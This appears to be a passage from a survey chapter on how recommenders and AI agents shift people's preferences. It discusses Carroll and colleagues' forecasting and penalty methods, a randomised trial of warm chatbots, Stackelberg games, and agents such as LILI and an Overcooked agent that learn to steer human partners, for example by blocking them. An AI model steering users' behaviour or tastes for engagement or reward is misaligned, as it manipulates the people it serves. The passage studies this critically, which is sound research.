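A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preference. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict a choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the actual ones, without any data on users' true preferences.

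The network's output therefore depends on the choice model. Suppose the network assigns a user a 70% probability of being a sports fan, and under the choice model fans click on a sports story 90% of the time and other users 20%. The predicted click rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If users with this history do click 69% of the time, training does not change the 70% estimate. If the choice model's click rates were instead 75% for fans and 15% for others, the same clicks would imply a 90% probability of being a fan.

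Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions over preferences can predict the same choices, though this caused little trouble in their simulation. They also found that worse choice models predicted unseen choices less accurately, so measuring this accuracy could help an operator improve a bad model. It would not help in the sports example, where both choice models fit the clicks perfectly.

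The effect of a new recommender can be forecast by letting it pick a slate, having a network simulate the user's choice, adding both to the history and repeating. Averaging many runs gives an estimate, before deployment, of how users' preferences would change. A forecast that starts today leaves out any effect the old recommender has already had, so a second network uses later choices to estimate what each user wanted at the beginning. A third then simulates how that user's preferences would have developed with a different recommender.

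Tests of the method used 10,000 ten-step histories from simulated users, because the true preferences of real people aren't available to compare with the inferred ones. The simulated users tended to shift towards preferences that suited the feed they expected to see. Their choices were also more predictable in some parts of the circle than in others. At 80 degrees, where β = 1, a user picks a matching item about 7 times as often as an opposite one in equal supply. At 270 degrees, where β = 4, the ratio is almost 3,000. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by moving users to 270 degrees.

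The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true dynamics. It also forecast well how preferences would develop on a random feed, a policy that was not in its training data. But the training data made that forecast easier, because in half of the histories the recommender showed the same even mixture as the random feed 80% of the time. In the other half, it picked at random from a set of narrower slates. A company's logs would contain far less evidence about a random feed, because they would come mostly from recommenders tuned for engagement. Even with the favorable training data, the network's estimates of how users' preferences would have developed from the start under another recommender were somewhat less accurate than its forecasts.

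### Penalising the predicted shifts

Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders to avoid unwanted shifts. For each item a user picks, they compare its value under the user's current preferences with its value under "safe" preferences, which are either the user's initial preferences or those the user would have developed on a random feed. The penalty is

D = Σ_t E[ u_t · x_t − u_t^safe · x_t ].

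Let E_now, E_initial and E_natural be the total value of the chosen items under the current, initial and random-feed preferences. Subtracting ν₁ times the first penalty and ν₂ times the second from E_now gives the objective

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) · E_now + ν₁ · E_initial + ν₂ · E_natural.

They gave the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. With access to the true dynamics, the results were:

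| Preferences used to score the choices | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty more than doubled the long-term recommender's total. Some increase was to be expected, because the penalised recommender was trained on that total. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company might disagree.

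D can be negative, so it is not a true distance. Choices made with the penalised long-term recommender score 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their current ones, so D is −0.93 for the initial preferences. The penalty measures how well the chosen items suit the safe preferences, so a user's preferences can change a lot without incurring it.

A company would not know the true dynamics, so it would have to train and evaluate its recommender on the learned model of users. With this approach, the penalised long-term recommender still scored higher, with an estimated total of 15.15 against 7.17 for the unpenalised one. The true totals were 15.52 and 3.36, so the estimate for the unpenalised system was more than twice its true value. Measured by random-feed preferences, that system's estimated score was +1.48, but its true score was −1.83. The estimates ranked the two systems correctly,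 but an operator who used them to check whether the unpenalised system was harmful might have approved it.

### Rewards that switch or drift

Neuroscientists face a similar estimation problem with animals, which cannot answer questions about their goals. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to everything an animal does. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary. As *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) describes their method, it represents the reward at time t as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps":

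R_t(s) = w₁(t) · g₁(s) + … + w_K(t) · g_K(s).

One map might give a high value to the place where a mouse finds water and another to its nest. The maps stay fixed while their weights change smoothly, for example as the mouse drinks or tires. The method uses only the animal's path as data. Ashwood and colleagues fitted it to animal behaviour and to simulated paths through a five-by-five grid, where they knew the true rewards.

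The smoothness assumption is essential. If the reward can take any value at any moment, a different reward could explain each action, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the usual ambiguity of reward learning then arises at every time step. It proposes looking for explanations in which the reward function switches only a few times, or in which all the reward functions share a small set of features.

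The interpretation of Alice's orders can depend heavily on such an assumption. Suppose she orders three salads, a burger, two salads and two burgers, one a month, and picks the dish that fits her phase 90% of the time. She may have switched once, after the sixth month, and ordered the first burger on a whim. Or she may have switched three times and always ordered what fitted her phase. If she has a 5% chance of switching each month, the single switch is about 40 times as likely as the three switches, but if the chance is 30%, the three switches are more likely. A long enough record would let the analyst estimate the switching rate, but eight orders would not.

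*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) introduces SWIRL, a method that models an animal as switching between goals such as finding water, resting and exploring. Each goal has its own reward function, and both the rewards and the animal's policy can depend on its recent history. If an animal leaves a water source after drinking, a model without memory could mistake this for a new goal. SWIRL outperformed models without history on simulated and real animal data.

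*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers both sudden switches and gradual change. In mice hunting crickets, the researchers inferred a small set of objectives that the animals switched between. In mice learning a labyrinth, they inferred how the rewards changed as the mice learned. The models predicted actions that had not been used to fit them, and could generate long stretches of realistic behaviour. These results support the models as predictors but do not confirm the inferred rewards, because different rewards can predict the same actions.

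In these models, the reward changes with time or with the animal's own experience. An operator could fit such a model to a person's clicks to learn when the person's interests changed. To learn whether a recommender caused the change, the operator would have to let the switching probabilities depend on what the recommender showed.

Researchers can also learn how rewards change by asking people. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) includes a method for changing rewards, which a 2019 paper by Chandrayee Basu and colleagues also covers. The method uses answers to hierarchical comparison questions and assumes a particular model of how the reward changes. Choosing questions well matters because a comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information. The method chooses them by "volume removal", picking the question whose answer should rule out the largest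 share of the remaining candidate models. Bıyık reports simulations and experiments.

Comparisons can reveal how preferences change. Suppose an assistant asks Alice to choose between a salad and a burger after a week of eating salads, and again after a week of eating burgers. If her answers differ, her preference depends on what she has been eating. If she only imagines the two weeks, her answers show how she expects her tastes to change, which may differ from how they would change.

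### How people adapt to a robot

A person steering a robot arm for the first time has wrong ideas about how it moves, and corrects them by watching what it does. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) learn the rule people follow in making these corrections. They model the person as having an internal parameter θ_H, which can represent beliefs about the robot's physics, a goal, or preferences about how to do the task. A neural network computes the next value of θ_H from its starting value and everything the person has seen and done.

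The data are the arm's positions and the person's actions. Tian and colleagues look for the network and starting θ_H that make those actions most likely, assuming that the person acts almost optimally given their current θ_H and plans as if the robot will not act by itself. In general, this would require solving a new planning problem every time θ_H changes. To avoid that, they approximate the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's best action.

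Suppose someone holds the joystick for 6 seconds on the first try, 7.5 on the second and 8.6 on the third. If they wanted to move the arm 60 centimetres each time, they thought it moved at 10 centimetres per second, then 8, then 7. If the true speed is 6, their error halved after each try, and the network can learn that rule. But they would have held the joystick for the same times if they had always believed the speed was 10 and their goal had moved from 60 to 75 to 86 centimetres. As with other attempts to separate values from beliefs, the modeller has to decide beforehand which of the two can change.

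Once the robot has the learned rule, it can plan in an MDP whose state includes θ_H, choosing actions for their effect on the person. Tian and colleagues tested whether the method recovers known learning rules in simulated people. In a study with real participants and a robot arm with seven joints, they found that it could help teach people to control the arm better. The arm's physics determines what people should learn in this task. If θ_H represents preferences instead, the same planner will change them to whatever gives the robot the most reward.

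### A randomised trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

In a large experiment on people's relationships with AI systems, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that behave like a friend, for example by showing emotion, joking and sharing supposed personal experiences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes how they created five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B by adding a pattern called a *steering vector* to its internal activations. The versions ranged from cold and formal (−1) through the model's normal behaviour (0) to very warm (+1). The median model released in 2025 would be at about 0.28 on this scale.

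In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and answered a final survey a month later. Almost nine in ten participants completed each trial. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters or British policy, and varied whether the chatbot could see earlier conversations.

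The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100, and considers whether each outcome could reflect a change in θ:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks | Could it be a change in θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 | Yes, if people came to score similar conversations differently, though the effect may be only satiation |
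| How helpful it is | +0.2, not significant | No significant change in the gap | No sign of one |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions | Possibly, since it is an evaluation of losing the chatbot |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week overall, and faster with warmer versions | Partly, but much of it is a belief about the chatbot |
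| Relying on it | +2.7 | The gap between personal and political conversations grew from 7.2 to 10.1 | Possibly, though habit or trust could also explain it |

Warm versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. This is the best candidate for a change in θ, because it concerns what people want next rather than how they rate a product they have just used. People also came to see the warm versions as more like a friend than a tool, and four weeks of use shifted their views on whether AI is conscious. These are beliefs, so they count as changes in θ only under Carroll and colleagues' broad definition. The trial found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

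Appeal and attachment both peaked with moderately warm versions and fell with the warmest. A designer who measured only the two extremes would miss this peak.

The average difference between warm and cold versions does not measure how much people changed. The 11-point gap in engagement was already there after the first conversation, when the chatbot had had almost no time to change anyone. A difference that grows or shrinks over the weeks is better evidence. Sadness at ending conversations rose faster with warmer versions, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit on the steering scale (p = 0.045). If this effect is linear, the gap between the warmest and coldest versions grew by about 3.7 points between the first and fourth weeks. Even this may reflect a change in the world rather than in θ, because most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about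 to lose daily access.

Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as liking and wanting diverging, since people enjoyed the warm chatbots less over time but became more attached to them. Estimates of θ would then depend on the kind of data, because people's taste for these chatbots would seem to fade if measured by enjoyment ratings but grow if measured by plans for future use. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that ratings from brief interactions, which developers commonly use for training, overestimate how much people will approve of warm behaviour in the long run.

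### Untried actions and missing baselines

Random assignment shows the average effect of each version, but each participant had the same version all month. Five versions allow about 95 trillion sequences over 20 conversations, and the trial tested five of them. To predict what happens when a chatbot starts warm and then turns cold, an analyst has to assume that some measurable θ summarises the effect of the earlier conversations. The problem is worse in ordinary logs, because the system chose its actions to serve a purpose rather than at random. Off-policy evaluation can reweight the logged actions, but it cannot supply results for actions the system never tried.

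Measuring influence also requires an untreated comparison group. Sadness at ending conversations rose with every version of the chatbot, so comparing only warm and cold versions would miss any effect they shared. The people who had a single conversation partly fill this gap, but they are not an exact inaction baseline because they had used the chatbot once and could keep using other chatbots. In the main trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support during the previous year.

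An operator can keep a random group of new users off the system as a control group, but detecting small effects requires large groups. Suppose answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the usual 5% level, the operator needs about 2,450 people in each group, or about 39,000 to detect a half-point effect. Even a tiny effect counts as influence, but a trial that detects no effect can only show that the average effect was probably small.

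### When asking changes the answer

Researchers can also change the answers people give without changing what those people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* demonstrates this with a driving game that has known rewards: −1 for each move, +1 for each coin and +50 for reaching the goal. People watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred.

Suppose the car starts six moves from the goal. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a reward of −1. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal, for a reward of −3. Someone who judges by the reward within the clip will prefer A. But after clip A the car is nine moves from the goal, so the best possible total is −1 + 50 − 9 = 40, while after clip B it is −3 + 50 − 3 = 44. Someone who judges by the quality of the driving decisions will prefer B, even though both people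 have the same reward function.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard or the other. Showing them the relevant quantity for each clip worked well for both standards, but it requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to apply a standard also worked well in the same game, but in a new game the training failed for one of the standards, perhaps because it was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some standards in some settings.

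A company that rewords its feedback question can therefore create an apparent change in θ. The paper also cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI system, so telling them what the data are for can also create an apparent change.

Repeated surveys may also affect what a trial measures. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' main trial rated the chatbot after every conversation and reported each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, which may have made them pay more attention to the feeling. This can't easily explain the differences between warm and cold versions, because everyone in that trial answered the same questions. But it could explain part of any difference between these participants and people who had only one conversation. To check, researchers could assign some participants to the full month of conversations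 but survey them only at the end, then compare their answers with those of participants surveyed throughout.

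## Games in which people and AI systems adapt to each other

People who know that a system learns from their answers can choose those answers to influence it. They may anticipate its next move, or resist, teach or mislead the system, and they may respond differently once the designers change the policy. In that case, a DR-MDP, which treats the person as part of the transition function, will give wrong predictions if the designers fitted that function to logs of the old policy.

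Game theory represents the person as a second player with goals and actions of their own. The assistance game does this too, but it gives both players the same reward, whereas a company and its users often want different things.

### Best responses, equilibria and leaders

A player's *best response* is the action that serves them best given what the other player does. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's action is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player (the leader) commits to an action first, knowing how the other (the follower) will respond.

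Suppose a video app queues a playlist of m hours for Alice every evening, and she watches for h hours. She would like to watch for θ hours. She also finds it annoying to stop before the playlist ends, or to search for more when it runs out. The app wants her to watch for one hour, but longer playlists cost it money. Each player tries to make a cost as small as possible:

- Alice's cost is ½(h − θ)² + ½(h − m)².
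- The app's cost is ½(h − 1)² + ½m².

Alice's best response is halfway between what she wants and what the app offers, h = (θ + m)/2. Suppose she would rather not watch at all, so θ = 0. If both players choose at the same time, the app has to take h as given, so queuing a playlist would only lower its payoff. In the only Nash equilibrium, the app therefore queues nothing and Alice watches nothing.

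If the app leads, it can take into account that Alice will watch half of whatever it queues. Substituting h = m/2 into the app's cost gives ½(m/2 − 1)² + ½m², which is lowest at m = 0.4, so the app queues 24 minutes and Alice watches 12. The app's cost falls from 0.50 to 0.40, while Alice's rises from 0 to 0.04. Performative prediction involves a similar contrast. A company that only retrains its model takes its users' behaviour as given, while one that deploys the performatively optimal model anticipates their response.

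### When tastes follow behaviour

So far θ has stayed at 0. Tian and colleagues point out that game models of human-robot interaction can capture how people react without capturing what they learn. To let Alice's taste change, suppose that θ moves halfway towards h after every evening, and that the app then recomputes its best playlist for the new θ.

If Alice and the app move simultaneously, she never watches anything, so θ stays at 0. If the app moves first, it queues (2 − θ)/5 hours and she watches for (1 + 2θ)/5 hours. Her θ rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.17, then 0.22, and approaches 1/3, where the time she watches equals the time she wants to watch.

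| | Playlist | Alice watches | Alice wants to watch | Alice's cost by her current θ | Alice's cost by her original θ | App's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| App leads, first evening | 24 min | 12 min | 0 min | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| App leads, long run | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min | 0 | 0.056 | 0.28 |
| App also plans for changes in θ, long run | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

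Alice ends up as satisfied in the last two rows as in the first, measured by her current θ. An operator who checked only her current satisfaction would see a small problem on the first evenings that went away by itself.

In the third row, the app chooses each playlist only for its effect on that evening's viewing, and the change in her taste, θ, is a side effect. The app in the last row takes that change into account and minimizes only its long-run average cost, so it incurs higher costs at first to bring θ up to half an hour.

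Simultaneous play doesn't preserve every taste. If Alice started out wanting half an hour, she would watch for 15 minutes without a playlist, and her θ would shrink by a quarter every evening. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this isn't influence, because the inaction policy also leaves the playlist empty.

### Resisting and misleading the app

Alice is easy to steer because she gives a best response every evening. Suppose she resolves to watch nothing, whatever the app queues. If the app predicts this, it gains nothing by queueing videos, so it queues none and her cost falls from 0.04 to 0. The resolution is hard to keep because, on an evening when a 24-minute playlist is waiting, her cost is 0.08 if she watches nothing and 0.04 if she watches half. She gains from watching nothing only if it changes what the app does later.

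Alice can also mislead the app about θ. Suppose the app queues nothing on a trial evening and records how long she watches. Someone who gives a best response watches for θ/2 hours, so the app doubles her viewing time to estimate θ. It then uses the best playlist for that estimate on the next 25 evenings. If Alice is honest, she watches nothing in the trial and has a loss of 0.04 on each later evening, for a total of 1. If she instead watches for half an hour in the trial, her loss that evening is 0.25. The app then estimates that she wants an hour every night and needs less encouragement, so it queues only 12 minutes. This reduces her loss to 0.01 on each later evening, for a total of 0.5 including the trial.

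Alice's bluff works only if the app stops learning after the trial. On later evenings she watches six minutes of a 12-minute playlist, so an app that kept learning could infer that θ is 0. In the paperclip example, the person's choice also misstated their preference, but it helped both players because they shared a goal. Alice's bluff instead raises the app's later costs from 0.40 to 0.425 an evening.

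Users of a recommender can also hide an interest. Suppose a clip is worth 2 to Alice, but she expects that watching it will bring ten similar clips, each worth −0.5 to her. She skips it because the total, 2 − 5, is negative. A learner that assumes her clicks reflect only her taste will infer that she dislikes the clip. If the designers later make the feed less repetitive, she may start watching such clips, and the learner will wrongly infer that θ has changed.

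Natural Bob and influenced Bob would also be answering strategically if each kept raising his scores to outweigh the other's. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting. The contest has no Nash equilibrium, because the loser can always give a higher score.

If the rating scale ran from −100 to +100, natural Bob would rate doing nothing +100 and influence −100, and influenced Bob would do the opposite. Under real-time reward, the agent would then earn the maximum at every step by leaving Bob as he started. This would protect natural Bob from influence, but it would also keep an influenced Bob influenced.

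### People playing against an adaptive machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested how well equilibria predict what people do. Participants moved a cursor to keep a bar on their screen as short as possible. The height of the bar depended on the cursor's position h and on a number m, which the machine chose and the participants could not see. The machine had a cost of its own. Both costs were quadratic, like those of Alice and the app, and the researchers chose them so that different equilibria would fall in different places. Their formulas imply these values:

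| Predicted outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each player correctly expects how the other reacts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Three experiments, with 20 people each, gave the machine different ways of adapting.

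In the first, the machine adjusted m to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest setting it held m at −0.2, and participants settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest it copied their position almost at once, and they settled near the point where the person leads. Fast adaptation made the machine a follower, which benefited the participants.

In the second experiment, the machine measured how participants reacted to small shifts in its policy, chose the best policy given those reactions, and repeated the process ten times. The policies moved towards the third outcome in the table. The participants' costs fell and the machine's rose, even though its estimates of their reactions were close to the theoretical values.

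The machine did much better in the third experiment, where it committed to a rule of the form m = L·h and searched for the best slope L. It tried two nearby slopes, compared its costs, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. In theory, the best slope is 5/11. The person's cost includes the terms (2/15)h − (22/75)m, which cancel when m = (5/11)h. The remaining terms are smallest at h = 0, so the person's best choice is also the position that minimizes the machine's cost. Participants moved towards that position, and the machine's final costs were not significantly above their minimum, although its slopes still differed significantly from 5/11.

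The machine never estimated the participants' cost function. An agent can therefore steer someone without inferring θ, and designers can't rule out influence by checking that a system has no model of its users' preferences.

It is less clear whether the machine harmed anyone, because the answer depends on the baseline, as measurements of influence also do. At the machine's optimum, a participant's predicted cost is 20% higher than when the person leads, but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

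The conditions favoured the theory because participants had one control, instant feedback and a goal the researchers assigned, so θ could not change. With only 20 people in each experiment, small differences between behaviour and prediction could also be statistically insignificant.

### A robot that fails on purpose

People who work with a robot often have wrong expectations of it. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, modelled this as a game in which the robot moves first and the person gives a best response to what they currently believe the payoffs are. In their experiment, a person and a robot arm cleared a table together. The person put cups in a blue bin and the robot put bottles in a red one. The robot did not know about a third bin, which it could knock into the blue one, and it could not lift the farther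 bottle while it was full of water. The payoff was the number of objects in the bins at the end:

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person has no reason to do more than clear the cups. The robot can teach them by trying both bottles and failing. The researchers assumed that a person who sees an action go wrong has a 90% chance of learning the best response to it. Over three rounds, trying both bottles each time then has an expected total of 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56, compared with 6.78 for always taking the nearest bottle and 6 for staying idle. Over two rounds, staying idle is best, because the person has too little time to use what they learn.

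Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one whose model assumed that a single mistake would teach people everything. The second robot started with the nearest bottle and then tried both, because its model predicted that the person would have emptied the far one. In one version of the experiment, six of ten participants had not emptied it. Across 60 participants, teams with the first robot scored 42% higher on average when the robot had to infer what people had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked them. The model still overestimated how quickly people learned, since only 73% of participants had learned by the second round, though all of them had by the third.

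Participants changed what they expected of the robot but wanted a clear table throughout, so θ changed only under the broad definition that includes beliefs. The robot also shared the participants' goal and showed them a real limitation. An agent with a different goal could use the same kind of plan to give people whatever expectations served that goal.

### Learning to influence a partner's strategy

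In a small table-clearing task, researchers can write down everything a person might learn. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) instead have a robot learn how its partner adapts. They assume the partner keeps one hidden strategy, z, during each interaction and may change it before the next, depending on what happened. One neural network uses the last interaction to predict the next z. A second uses z to predict what the robot will observe and what reward it will get. Training both networks on this data gives the robot a summary of the partner's strategy, although it never observes the strategy directly.

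The LILI method maximises the robot's total reward over many interactions. The robot gets no separate bonus for influencing its partner, but it learns to do so whenever some of the partner's strategies are more convenient for it than others. In one simulation, a robot chased a hidden target that moved around a circle. The target's direction depended on whether the robot finished inside or outside the circle. The robot learned to stop slightly short of the target or overshoot it, which kept the target near the robot's starting point.

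Xie and colleagues also taught a robot to block shots in air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from the last block. A standard learning method blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, and LILI blocked 91%. The blocker got a bonus for blocks on the left, and LILI drew 41% of the opponent's shots there. Against a version that considered only the current interaction, the opponent spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right.

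The only human opponent was an expert who took 40 shots against each of two robots. The standard method blocked 18, and the version of LILI without influence blocked 29. The researchers could not use the full version because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed against a human's less precise shots. The human test is therefore evidence that LILI can predict a person who adapts, but not that it can influence one.

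*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) rewards the agent for steering its partner towards a strategy that stays the same, which makes the partner easier to predict. If the strategy reflects what a person wants, the agent is in effect rewarded for keeping that person from changing. *RILI* (2022) covers partners who change how they adapt, while both earlier methods assume that the way a partner adapts is fixed.

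In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested influence on people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Their agents learned only from recordings of people playing with each other. Ten people then played with the trained agents, for 30 games with each method in each kitchen.

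In one task, the reward doubled when the human partner delivered the soup. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner, and in one game the partner dropped an onion to pick the plate up and serve the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used this tactic, but the recordings contained its parts, such as people leaving plates on counters and picking up nearby plates. The agent received more reward than agents that imitated the recorded players.

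In another task, soups made only of tomatoes earned double the reward. The agent estimated its human partner's strategy from recent moves, blocked the partner when they seemed to be heading for onions, and went back to its own work when they turned to tomatoes. It scored higher than agents that ignored the partner's strategy. When Hong and colleagues replaced the human with a program that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same. This suggests the advantage came from changing what people did.

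Hong and colleagues also report that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because a game starts with empty pots, so any team needs time to deliver its first soup.

### Changing what people do and changing what they want

A player who switches to tomatoes because a robot is blocking the onions may want exactly what they wanted before. The cooking game that Carroll and colleagues imagined, where people come to enjoy whichever task they do, is a variant of Overcooked in which the reward changes too. Nobody has run it as an experiment. The player's reward at each step is

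R_θ = change in score + θ · [onion delivered] + (1 − θ) · [plate delivered],

where each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and a finished soup adds 25 to the score. Each onion delivery moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate delivery moves it halfway to 0.

The formula shows how much a robot that uses real-time reward gains by blocking the plates. For a player who starts at θ = 0, the first three onion deliveries are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.75 in enjoyment, and the next three are worth almost 2.8 in total. One plate per soup would have been worth 1, so the robot gains up to 2 per soup. If the team makes one fewer soup because of the blocking, the robot needs about 13 more soups to make up the loss.

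While the robot is blocking the plates, an observer can't tell whether the player's reward has changed. Even if the player keeps delivering onions afterwards, they may just expect the robot to get in the way again. A new partner who clearly never blocks anything would help separate the possibilities:

| What the blocking changed | Plates blocked | Plates free, same robot | Plates free, new partner |
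|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the player could reach | Onions | Plates | Plates |
| What the player expects from the robot | Onions | Onions | Plates |
| What the player enjoys (θ) | Onions | Onions | Onions |

Practice could also produce the result in the last row, if the player has become so quick with onions that delivering them now earns a higher score. The researchers could check this by letting the player choose a task when the score no longer counts.

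Hong and colleagues wanted their agent to change people's strategies for the rest of a game, even after it stopped blocking them. Such a lasting change would rule out the first row but not the second. The rule that people come to enjoy what they do is also an assumption. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) builds models of changing preferences from findings such as operant conditioning, in which a hungry rat given food for pressing a button presses it more often. It acknowledges that these findings are about behaviour, and that treating them as changes in preference requires a further assumption.

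### When equilibrium is a poor prediction

Many games have several equilibria, and game theory often doesn't determine which one people will reach. If two cooks can pass plates over either of two counters, it is an equilibrium for both to use the left one and another for both to use the right one. Agents that train with copies of themselves settle on one convention and may ignore objects anywhere else. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) notes that these conventions rarely appear in human play.

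Predictions also fail when the modeller is wrong about the person's payoffs. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked, where the orders are for soups of three onions or three tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions may fetch only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a range of simulated partners still added onions, which produced mixed soups that scored nothing. All its training partners had aimed for a high score, so the paper recommends adding partners with other preferences, including preferences that lower the score.

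People may also reason fewer or more steps ahead than a model assumes. Chasnov and colleagues point out that their participants could have countered the machine by thinking about its policy, that the machine could then have modeled theirs, and so on indefinitely. The researchers saw no sign of this in trials that lasted less than a minute, but someone who uses the same app for years has much longer to work out what it responds to.

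An equilibrium that predicts today's behaviour well may not last if θ is changing. On her first evening with the leading app, Alice watches for 12 minutes, which is the correct equilibrium for θ = 0, but in the long run she watches for 20 minutes.

Language-model assistants are a harder case, because the players' actions are whole conversations and both sides can change. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users who did not learn from one training round to the next, while Kirk and colleagues gave real people a chatbot that stayed the same for a month. Each study let only one side adapt, so neither could show how the two would eventually behave if both adapted. Hong and colleagues say their own findings should be tested in dialogue.

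Designers can also let people control the agent directly, so that they don't have to steer it through their behaviour. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people who play Overcooked with an AI partner can set three of its habits (delivering dishes, putting onions in pots and plating soup) to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage". Someone who likes plating can discourage the partner from doing it instead of racing it to the plates. But people choose these settings according to their current θ. A player who has come to enjoy handling onions because an earlier partner blocked the plates will ask the next one to leave the onions to them.
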